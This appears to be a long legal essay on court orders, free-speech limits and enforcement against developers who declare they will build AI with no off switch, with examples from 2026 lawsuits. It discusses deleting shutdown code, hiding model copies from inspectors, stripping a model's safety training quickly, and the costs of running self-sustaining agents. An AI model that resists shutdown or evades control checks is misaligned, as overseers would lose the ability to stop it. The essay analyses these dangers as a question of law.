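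The motion would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The restrictions on development would also apply to Altman, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists the other requests, which are mostly about consumers. OpenAI would have to keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT, stop misrepresenting its safety, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) says the filing describes the situation "in dire terms".

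Uthmeier's lawyers argued that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed" the injunction, because OpenAI's leaders had called for AI development to slow down. They wrote that the company had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said.

The argument is clever but probably wrong, because a company can support a law that binds its whole industry and still object to a court order that binds only itself. OpenAI made roughly this point when its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

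OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, so a judge might conclude that nothing urgent was left to stop. Uthmeier could reply that OpenAI can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and that American courts generally don't let a defendant defeat a case by temporarily stopping the challenged conduct. The judge also has to consider how much harm the models have done. The motion cites reports of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but as Walker and Lotz note, most of those investigated so far are not known to have hurt anyone outside the companies.

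A state attorney general has advantages that the nonprofits lack. He represents the public, so he doesn't have to show an injury of his own, and Florida's trade practices law lets him sue anyone "likely to violate" it. But he may have trouble explaining why one county judge in Florida should decide what a California company may build. An order about how OpenAI treats Florida's children would be much easier to defend.

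The motion was still pending on 13 November, according to Claims Journal. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, mainly over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. These states want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. No company can currently prove that, so the order would in practice be a ban.

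### Black holes and frost-resistant potatoes

People have gone to court before to stop research they believed could destroy the world. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy in Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

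Sancho and Wagner relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions in advance. The judge dismissed the case that September because the collider wasn't a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million towards it, less than a tenth of the cost, and didn't control it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It found no credible threat of harm, and said that the alleged injury, "destruction of the earth", was in no way attributable to the US government's failure to write a report. An order against the US government also wouldn't have stopped the collider in Geneva.

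Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint in the same year from a German citizen who wanted her government to use its influence to halt the experiments. The judges held that she had to give a coherent account of how the disaster she feared might happen, however large it would be, and that a general distrust of physics wasn't enough.

A campaign against engineered bacteria had more success. Scientists at the University of California had altered a common bacterium so that it no longer helped frost form on leaves, and wanted to spray it on a potato field. The National Institutes of Health approved the test. The activist Jeremy Rifkin and his organisation sued, arguing among other things that the bacteria might spread and affect the climate. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against the test because the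 agency had not properly assessed what would happen if the bacteria spread. But it overturned a wider order that stopped the agency from approving any other releases.

The judges ruled only that the agency had skipped a step, which is much easier for a court to judge than whether the bacteria were dangerous. After further government review, outdoor tests of frost-resistant plants went ahead in California in 1987, and none of the feared harm followed.

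*Heckler* is of limited use against the laboratory founder because he has no federal grant and needs no federal approval, so no agency has skipped a required review. If Congress created a licensing system, an opponent could challenge his licence by arguing that the regulator hadn't studied what would happen if nobody could stop his model. A successful challenge would only delay him, though a delay would be more useful before training than after release.

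### Small chances of enormous harm

The collider case ended before any judge had to weigh the evidence about black holes. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson asked what a judge should have done. The obvious method is to multiply the probability of the disaster (p) by the loss it would cause (L), and order the project stopped if the result exceeds the cost of stopping it (C), or p × L > C.

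That works for an ordinary factory, but for a catastrophe that kills a million people, L is about $13 trillion at the value US regulators put on a life. If halting the founder's project would waste his $300 million, the judge should stop it whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 1 in 43,000. Freezing the five companies might cost $1 trillion, which raises the threshold to about 1 in 13. For the end of the world, L is so large that almost any p would justify an order, so a claimant could stop almost anything by imagining a big enough disaster.

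The judge also needs a value for p. Johnson notes that she couldn't check the physics herself, and that nearly everyone who could had some connection to the field whose members wanted the collider. He suggests that she instead examine the people and the process behind the safety assessment. The theory might be wrong, or the scientists might have made a mistake, overlooked something, or had reasons to want a particular answer. He adds that the safety argument had changed several times. Physicists first said such machines were too weak to make black holes, then that any black holes would evaporate, and later that natural collisions in space would already have destroyed dense stars if the danger were real.

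Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg express the same worry mathematically in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The total risk is the average of the risk if the safety argument is sound and the risk if it is flawed, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they have made a serious error, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error.

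Johnson's questions lead to a different result for AI than for the collider. The people with the most to gain from the collider experiment said it was safe, which was a reason to doubt them. The leaders of the largest AI companies have even more to gain, yet they say their work is dangerous. A judge who discounts self-serving testimony has less reason to discount their warnings, though critics who call the warnings marketing would disagree.

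The founder, by contrast, says his model will be kind, and he has raised several hundred million dollars on that belief. He also thinks it would be wrong to shut the model down even if someone proved him mistaken. He therefore fails most of Johnson's checks. A judge could reasonably give his assurances almost no weight, but she would still lack evidence that the model is dangerous.

### A declared aim or a confessed risk

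In one respect, the founder, who wants people to lose control of his model, is clearly easier to stop than the executive, who only warns that they might. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction has to predict what the defendant will do, and the founder has said what he plans to do. If a court treated an AI without an off switch as a nuisance, he would be a person who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice. The executive would answer that she proposes to keep her model under human control and is paying engineers to achieve that.

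The balance of hardships also favours an order against the founder. In property disputes, courts will order someone who knowingly builds a garage on a neighbour's land to demolish it, whereas someone who misread the boundary may only have to pay. If the law required an off switch, the expense of restoring one that the founder had removed on principle would likewise carry little weight. An order to keep the switch would also cost him far less than an order to stop all work. Against the executive, an order to keep the switch would achieve almost nothing, since her company already tries to keep one. A claimant who thinks that isn't enough has to ask for something drastic, as the nonprofits did.

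But the executive has said more about harm. She has admitted that her product might be disastrous, while the founder's statement is about control and he denies that anyone will get hurt. She is also better placed to know, because her company has built some of the most capable systems in the world and his has released nothing.

Some invented figures show how this could matter.

| | Founder | Warning executive |
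|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing the model | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that people then lose control of it | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 1% | 10% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 0.5% | 1% |

Suppose one developer declares that he intends to build uncontrollable AI, while another has made no such declaration but has a more capable model. His declaration makes loss of control ten times as likely as it is at her company, but her model is twice as dangerous overall because it can do more. If his model were as capable as hers, it would be five times as dangerous as hers. A declared aim therefore can't replace a test of what the model can do.

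Both chances in the last row are well below "likely", so both defendants would probably win under *Winter*, though either might lose under Justice Ryan's sliding scale. An order based on the executive's confession would also give other executives a reason to keep their estimates private.

On balance, a developer's declared aim of building uncontrollable AI makes an injunction easier to get, but only a narrow one that protects human oversight, and only if the claimant separately shows that the model is dangerous and that the law forbids the plan. A developer's admission that its AI is risky is better evidence of danger than a declared aim. Such an admission supports a much wider order, but a wider order is harder to win because it would do so much damage if the judge were wrong.

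### An order against the founder

Suppose California's attorney general sues the founder under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that an unstoppable model would be a public nuisance. The attorney general doesn't need to have lost money to sue, or to post a bond to get a preliminary injunction. Private claimants usually have to post one to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be a mistake, and a nonprofit seeking to halt a large AI company's work might need a very large one.

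If the attorney general has only the announcement as evidence, he should lose. Building a model without an off switch isn't a recognised nuisance, and nobody knows what the unfinished model will be able to do. His case would be much stronger if government testers found that an early version could break into hospital computers, or if the founder's own safety staff had warned him that it might kill people. A judge could then treat the plan somewhat as the Illinois court treated the waste at Wilsonville. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, removing the switch could itself be unlawful, and the attorney general would find it much easier to argue that there was a legal wrong.

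A cautious judge would leave most of the founder's work alone. Until trial, her order might say:

1. The company may not continue training the model unless engineers approved by the court have confirmed, within the past 30 days, that people can promptly stop it and every copy of it.
2. Nobody at the company may disable the shutdown mechanism, or move the model to a computer that the engineers cannot inspect.
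3. Someone other than the founder must have the authority and the means to use the mechanism.
4. The company may not release the model or connect it to the internet without the court's permission.
5. The order ends after 12 months unless the judge renews it.

The first term forbids training without an off switch, instead of ordering the company to build one, partly because of how appeals work in California. An appeal there automatically suspends an injunction that orders a party to do something, but not one that forbids something. If the judge ordered the company to install an off switch, the founder could appeal and keep training without one for a year or more.

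The order should also avoid words such as "safe" and "aligned", because the founder has to be able to tell what would count as contempt of court. An engineer can time how long it takes to stop every copy, but experts might never agree on whether a model is aligned with human values. The limit on releasing the model is clear enough, but it raises a free-speech question if the founder wants to publish the code.

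A judge can't supervise compliance with an order to stop development herself, but courts have some experience of using engineers to monitor a technology company. When Microsoft settled its antitrust case with the US government in the early 2000s, the court's judgment set up a committee of three software experts, paid by Microsoft, who could inspect its source code but had to keep what they learned confidential. The oversight lasted until 2011. Engineers monitoring an AI developer would have a harder job, because a model might behave differently under test than in use, and a single hidden copy would defeat the order.

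Inspectors checking compliance with the order would need access to the company's records of computing power as well as its code. If the company rented enough chips to train two models but showed the inspectors only one, they could ask what the other chips were for. The company's engineers would probably be the best source of information, and the judge could require the founder to give each of them a copy of the order. The order would also bind the engineers, along with anyone outside the company who knew about it and helped the founder break it, such as a friend who agreed to store a copy of the model.

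If the founder disobeyed the order, the judge could fine the company every day or jail him until he complied. These penalties work only while he is still able to comply. Once he has released a model that really can't be stopped, the judge can punish him for breaking the order, but the punishment won't undo the release.

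## Free-speech objections

An order that stops the laboratory founder from publishing his model may restrict his speech, and his lawyers would certainly argue that it does. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech.

Judges usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that targets speech because of its message. The government must then show that it has a compelling reason and restricts no more speech than necessary, and it usually loses. If a law has another aim and burdens speech only as a side effect, judges apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important reason and a reasonable fit between the law and that reason, and the government often wins.

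### Arguing that AI should replace people

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is directed to producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television reporter to a rally and said on film that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. A jury convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform, and the Court threw out the conviction.

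The advocate's essays don't come close to inciting imminent lawless action, since nobody who read them could build a successor to humanity that same day. Even if Congress made building one a crime, she could still urge people to defy the ban someday. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court protected a protester who shouted, as police cleared a road, that the crowd would take the street later.

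One could object that *Brandenburg* suits riots better than AI, since an essay that persuades ten gifted engineers to spend five years on an unstoppable model might do more harm than a speech to an angry mob. But those five years also give critics time to answer the essay and the government time to stop the engineers. Justice Brandeis reasoned similarly in 1927, writing that the remedy for dangerous ideas is more speech, unless the emergency leaves no time for it.

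The Constitution doesn't protect asking someone to commit a particular crime. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2008 that the First Amendment doesn't protect offers to take part in illegal transactions, and a job advertisement for a banned AI project would be such an offer.

Threats are also unprotected. Billy Counterman sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages over two years, and he told her in one of them to die. A Colorado court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he was at least reckless about whether people would take his messages as threats of violence.

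A developer who posts "My agent will kill everyone in Tucson on Friday" could be guilty of making a threat even if he has no agent and was joking, as long as he knew people might well believe him. Joking is a better defence to attempted murder, which requires intent to kill. "AI will replace us within a century" is a prediction rather than a threat.

### Using opinions as evidence

Under a purpose test, prosecutors would rely largely on what the developer had said. He could object that the law is really punishing his opinions.

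The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). Todd Mitchell, who was black, had been discussing a scene from the film *Mississippi Burning* with friends. He asked whether they felt "hyped up to move on some white people" and pointed out a white boy. The group beat the boy, who was in a coma for four days. Wisconsin law raised the maximum sentence from two years to seven because Mitchell had chosen his victim by race, and the judge sentenced him to four. The Court unanimously upheld the sentence, holding that prosecutors may use a defendant's speech to prove motive, intent or the elements of a crime.

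A developer could try to distinguish Wisconsin v. Mitchell on the ground that Mitchell's act was a crime regardless of motive, while removing an AI system's off switch is legal. That argument would probably fail, because the Court compared Wisconsin's law to the federal ban on job discrimination, under which an employer's motive can make an otherwise lawful dismissal unlawful.

*Dawson v. Delaware* (1992) limits the use of a defendant's beliefs as evidence at sentencing. David Dawson escaped from prison and murdered a woman. The jury chose the death penalty after hearing that he belonged to the Aryan Brotherhood, a white racist prison gang. He and his victim were both white, and prosecutors hadn't shown that his gang had committed or endorsed any violence. The Supreme Court held that the evidence proved only his "abstract beliefs" and that using it violated the First Amendment.

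If prosecutors charged the founder with the hypothetical offence of building a dangerous AI so that nobody can stop it, they could show why he ordered the shutdown code deleted by playing a podcast in which he says that AI deserves its freedom. The recording would be irrelevant to a charge of tax evasion, just as Dawson's gang membership was irrelevant in his case. The bar-admission cases similarly distinguish between what an applicant believes and what he intends to do.

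Jurors may not observe that distinction. After hearing the founder say that human extinction "would be OK", they may want to convict him of whatever he is charged with. A judge can exclude evidence if its unfair effect on the jury would substantially outweigh its value as evidence, and should probably exclude that remark if the prosecution already has his announcement about the off switch. The hypothetical offence protects him more than the Constitution does, because it also requires his conduct to corroborate his words.

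### Code, weights and chatbot output

The lone developer would argue that his agent is speech because he wrote it. Decisions by three appeals courts between 1999 and 2001 give this argument some support. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit discussed those decisions in February 2026.

In *Bernstein*, a professor wanted to publish encryption software without an export licence. The judges held that his source code, the version of a program that people can read, was expressive because cryptographers used it to state and test ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never took place. *Junger* went further and protected source code in general, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

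In *Corley*, the defendant had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The court said that a programmer who gives instructions to a computer isn't speaking in the constitutional sense, one who shares code with other programmers is, and one who addresses the program's users may or may not be. It still upheld the law against such programs, because the law targeted what the code did rather than the information it conveyed.

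The Third Circuit's own case involved Defense Distributed, a group that publishes files for printing guns. The group sued over a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to distribute such files to residents who aren't licensed or registered gun manufacturers. The court held that anyone who claims First Amendment protection for code must show that the particular use of it expresses ideas. It said judges should consider the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it conveys. The court also rejected the comparison of code to a musical score, because writing a score doesn't make anything happen. It noted that nobody has a right to rob a bank, even though doing so may be the best way to teach bank robbery.

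Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files did or communicated, and it had turned down a chance to add those details. The court didn't decide that gun files are unprotected. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered by the First Amendment "without more". New Jersey had chosen not to respond, but the justices asked it to, which suggests that at least one of them was interested. The state filed its brief on 25 November, and the petition is still pending (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026).

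Under either approach, the lone developer is probably speaking when he posts readable source code for other programmers to study, but he isn't speaking when he starts the agent on a rented server. The Third Circuit added that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware aren't automatically unconstitutional, and an agent that copies itself onto other people's machines closely resembles a virus.

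Model weights are harder to classify. Printed 500 to a page, a trillion weights would fill two billion pages that nobody could read. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* notes that courts have repeatedly upheld comparable restrictions on source code, which is far more expressive than "opaque model weights". Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against protecting weights as speech.

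Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, that large language models have a clear claim to be "a form of pure speech themselves" because of how people make them and what they are made of. Laws restricting them would then face strict scrutiny. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to the US government, also discussed in Lawfare, warning that courts may find that export controls on publishing weights implicate the First Amendment. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* argues that open models communicate ideas and that limits on sharing them interfere with researchers' freedom, but accepts that this freedom isn't absolute.

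The sceptics seem to have the better argument about a law that requires an off switch. Most people download weights to run them, and a shutdown rule applies to what the model does when it runs. A total ban on publishing weights might deserve some scrutiny, because researchers learn from studying them. Even if a court treated the weights as speech, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley*, and uphold a narrow rule for dangerous models.

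A limit on training is even further from speech. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* imagined a ban on models above a certain size and noted that supporters of the ban would say it regulates computation, not expression. Congress could defend the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill the same way.

The founder might also argue that shutting the model down would violate the free-speech rights of the model, or of the people who want to hear from it. A federal judge considered part of this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother claimed that a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones* had led her 14-year-old son to kill himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain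 "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, and that she limited her ruling with the words "at this stage". The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis "cursory". AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* argues that chatbot replies easily qualify as speech under existing tests, which cover even recipes and instruction manuals.

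Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues (2024) that courts should give AI output less protection than speech itself, as they do with listening and the use of loudspeakers. A city can limit the volume of a loudspeaker truck whatever the driver says. A rule requiring an off switch is similar, since it applies equally to a model that recites poetry and one that praises the idea of AI replacing humans.

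### Orders not to publish

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens. American judges distrust such orders more than later punishment, because the public never gets to hear the speech and judge it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't met its heavy burden of justification.

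*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the best-known case in which a judge stopped publication. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. Judge Robert Warren knew the article didn't give complete building instructions, but he thought it might help another country get the bomb sooner. He feared that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all" and issued a preliminary injunction.

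The order lasted about six months. That September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court decided whether Warren was right.

*Progressive* helps a government that wants to stop the founder from publishing his weights, because the judge let a small chance of enormous harm outweigh the right to publish. Stopping the founder may also be easier to justify than stopping Morland, whose readers would still have needed plutonium and a large industrial programme, whereas someone who downloads a finished model needs only computers. But Warren had a statute that expressly covered nuclear secrets, and no comparable statute covers AI models. The case also shows that an order against publication can quickly become pointless.

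Requiring a licence to publish can also be a prior restraint. In *Bernstein*, the judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse an export licence for encryption code and no firm deadline for a final decision. A law that required approval before anyone published a dangerous model would be more likely to survive a free-speech challenge if it listed the grounds for refusal, set a short deadline for decisions and provided a quick appeal to a judge.

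### Permits and contracts as punishment

Officials can punish a speaker without prosecuting anyone. After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, urged companies to reconsider doing business with the National Rifle Association. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook unrelated violations at the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRA's suit to continue, because officials may not coerce private companies to suppress views they dislike. In 2025, however, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

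A regulator who dislikes successionism can't use threats to make a bank or cloud provider drop a customer who advocates it. The company can still choose to drop her on its own.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tests how this principle applies to AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said so publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and barring military contractors from doing business with it.

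Calvert (2026) writes in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* that Anthropic claims it was punished for publicly expressing its position and sticking to it. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government was punishing the company for expressing its position or for sticking to it.

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government was punishing Anthropic for its expression. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies heavily on the government's statements. A Pentagon memo justified the designation partly by the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric". The limits on Claude had been in place for two years, during which the government gave Anthropic security clearance and praised its work. Three days before the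 announcement, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company *essential* to national security and compel it to supply the model, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive, and Lin held that the government had not proved this.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a designation under a different statute. According to the extracts in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority agreed that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given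 it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only when he finally refused the contract term. The dissenting judge thought the statute didn't authorise the exclusion, so didn't address the speech question.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Lin was also considering the president's order and the ban on contractors. A customer can reasonably reject a supplier that won't accept its terms. But a contract dispute is a much less plausible reason to make an army boot manufacturer stop using Claude in its accounts department.

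Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

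If the Pentagon refused to buy the founder's model because it had no off switch, he would lose under either court's reasoning, since a military may require that it be able to shut down the software it uses. He would have a much stronger case if officials had known for a year that the model had no off switch, but blacklisted him only the morning after he mocked them on a podcast.

### Developers who learn to keep quiet

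A law that penalises declarations gives developers a reason not to make them. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers plan to build uncontrollable AI and six announce it. The authorities notice those six and discover one of the four who say nothing. If a new law leads five of the six to keep quiet, and the authorities still find only a quarter of the silent developers, they will find about three developers instead of seven. That may still be an improvement if the law lets the authorities stop those three, when before they could only watch the seven, but a law that depends on declarations becomes less useful as developers learn how it works.

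The founder's silence would matter less than that of the executive who warns about her systems. The public loses little if it never hears his philosophy, but she knows more than almost anyone outside the industry about how her systems fail, and nobody can force her to give interviews.

In *Mitchell*, the Supreme Court dismissed a similar worry as too speculative, namely that people would suppress bigoted opinions in case they later committed a crime and had those opinions read out at trial. The executive's fear is much more plausible, because her remarks are about the product she sells. The nonprofits suing the five AI companies already quote many such remarks in their complaint, and Florida's attorney general has tried to use OpenAI's support for a slowdown as grounds for an injunction against the company. In a brief that Judge Lin cited, 38 people who work on AI warned that the measures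 against Anthropic "chill[] professional debate" about the technology's risks. However, they were supporting Anthropic, and they were writing about a much harsher penalty than having one's words quoted in court.

Requiring every large developer to report how it would shut its model down and what happened in tests would keep a worrying report from singling anyone out. But the First Amendment also limits what the government can make a company say. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require plain facts, such as whether a model has a working shutdown mechanism, but less tolerant of compelled opinions. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to publish a "probability of losing control" might fail for the same reason, because the number is mostly judgement.

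Lawmakers could also promise not to use some warnings against the people who give them. American pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal. A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's good-faith risk estimate out of a negligence trial but still allow it as evidence that he wanted control to fail. Developers could then speak freely about risks, and the rule wouldn't protect those who wanted control to fail. However, victims would lose some of their best evidence that a company knew about the danger.

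Employees can supply information that their employers withhold. The First Amendment doesn't stop a private employer from firing an engineer for talking to a journalist, so she needs a statute to protect her. SB 53, California's AI transparency law, protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. But the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer told by the founder to delete shutdown code may not qualify, even though she is probably the best witness. Congress or California could fix this by protecting anyone who works on a covered model.

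### Europe's approach

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU country, protects freedom of expression but expressly allows governments to restrict it. A restriction must have a basis in law, serve a listed aim such as national security, public safety or preventing crime, and be "necessary in a democratic society". Judges decide whether a restriction is necessary mostly by asking whether it is proportionate.

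The European Court of Human Rights held in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) that Article 10 protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", as the advocate's essays do. But the court lets states punish some speech that doesn't incite imminent lawless action. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a Basque newspaper in France printed a cartoon of the collapsing towers with a caption saying that everyone had dreamed of it and Hamas had done it. A French court fined the cartoonist €1,500 for condoning terrorism, and the European court upheld the fine in 2008. An American court would almost certainly have protected him. If an AI agent killed several thousand people and the advocate celebrated the next morning, she would face some risk of punishment in France if the killings counted as terrorism, but she would be safe in Ohio.

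European judges also allow some prior restraints, but examine them closely. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain could temporarily stop newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, but not after the book was published in the United States. By the same reasoning, a judge could bar the founder from releasing the weights until somebody else published them. The judge might not have to decide whether weights are speech, because she could assume they are and ask whether the order is proportionate.

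Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects employees' speech more than the First Amendment does. A Berlin care home dismissed Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse, after she filed a criminal complaint about dangerous understaffing. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for her in 2011, holding that German courts should have protected her from her employer. An AI engineer in Berlin could rely on that decision even if no whistleblower statute covered her.

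Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, thinks the Anthropic dispute could not have taken the same form in Europe. But European defence procurement rules let a government exclude a bidder it considers too unreliable for national security, so a quieter version of the dispute is easy to imagine there.

### What the advocate and the founder may say

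The advocate can publish essays, give talks and raise money for both. No American prosecutor could convict her for that, and courts would also strike down a tax on successionist books or a rule against hiring successionists at state universities. Police, like anyone else, may read what she publishes. If she later helps to build something illegal, *Mitchell* lets a jury hear her essays as evidence of her motive.

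The founder's position depends on what he is doing at the time. The last column below assumes that Congress has passed a law requiring dangerous models to have a working off switch.

| What the founder does | Is it speech? | What the government could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Says that AI deserves its freedom | Yes | Use it as evidence of his motive |
| Announces that his next model will have no off switch | Yes | Inspect the company and use the announcement as evidence |
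| Publishes a paper on how to remove shutdown code | Yes | Nothing, unless he means it to help someone commit a crime |
| Publishes the model's source code | Probably | Restrict it because of what it does |
| Publishes the weights | Disputed | Restrict them, more easily than source code |
| Trains or runs the model | No | Order him to stop until the switch works |

Most of the court order sketched in the previous section would survive a First Amendment challenge, because keeping a shutdown mechanism and admitting inspectors aren't speech. The ban on releasing the model without the court's permission is the weakest part. The judge could make the ban easier to defend by limiting it to the weights and working code, so that the founder could still publish his research and speak freely about the judge. She should also promise to rule on any request for permission within a couple of weeks, and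 let him appeal immediately if she denies it.

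## Enforcing the law against individuals and small groups

A judge could lawfully order the lone developer to stop running his agent, because running it isn't speech, but someone would first have to find him. The laboratory founder is easy to find because he has an office, investors and thousands of rented chips. Most people who have actually announced AI that needs no human operator are more like the lone developer. The maker of ChaosGPT was anonymous, and Sigil Wen paid for Automaton's servers with his own credit cards.

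Large companies have good reason not to declare that they intend to build uncontrollable AI, because it would alarm customers, insurers and regulators. Hobbyists have less to lose and may want the attention. They also fall far below the size thresholds in the AI statutes, and they may live in countries whose governments have no interest in stopping them.

### What a small group can build

Suppose a group of friends has $50,000 and can rent AI chips for $2 an hour each. That buys 25,000 hours on one chip. If the chip has a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of it, the group can perform about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, roughly a ninth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations in the California and New York laws would cost them nearly $140 million.

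Individuals and small groups don't need to train a model from scratch, because they can download one. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In late 2026 the leading open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. If a legislature takes two years to respond to a dangerous ability in a closed model, anyone will probably be able to download an open-weight model with the same ability by then.

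Changing a downloaded model takes little time or computing power. In 2024 Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single chip. Under the European Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its maker's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, so Volkov's change would fall far below the threshold.

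Running a model costs more, but an individual can often afford it. OpenAI designed its open-weight gpt-oss-120b to fit on one 80-gigabyte chip. A trillion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a server with eight such chips. At $2 an hour per chip, that server costs $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year. Qu and colleagues cite a smaller Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or less than $9,000 a year.

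Making an agent that supports itself is harder. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that an agent's small early mistakes tend to build up over a long task, and that its attempts to improve itself can break things that used to work. Models have become better at long tasks since then, so these weaknesses protect the public less than they did.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is the closest precedent for software that its makers deliberately made unstoppable. It is a "mixer", which hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user sends, for example, 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) to a pool and gets a kind of password, which they later use to withdraw 100 ether to a different address. If thousands of other people use the same pool, an observer can't easily tell which deposit belongs to which withdrawal.

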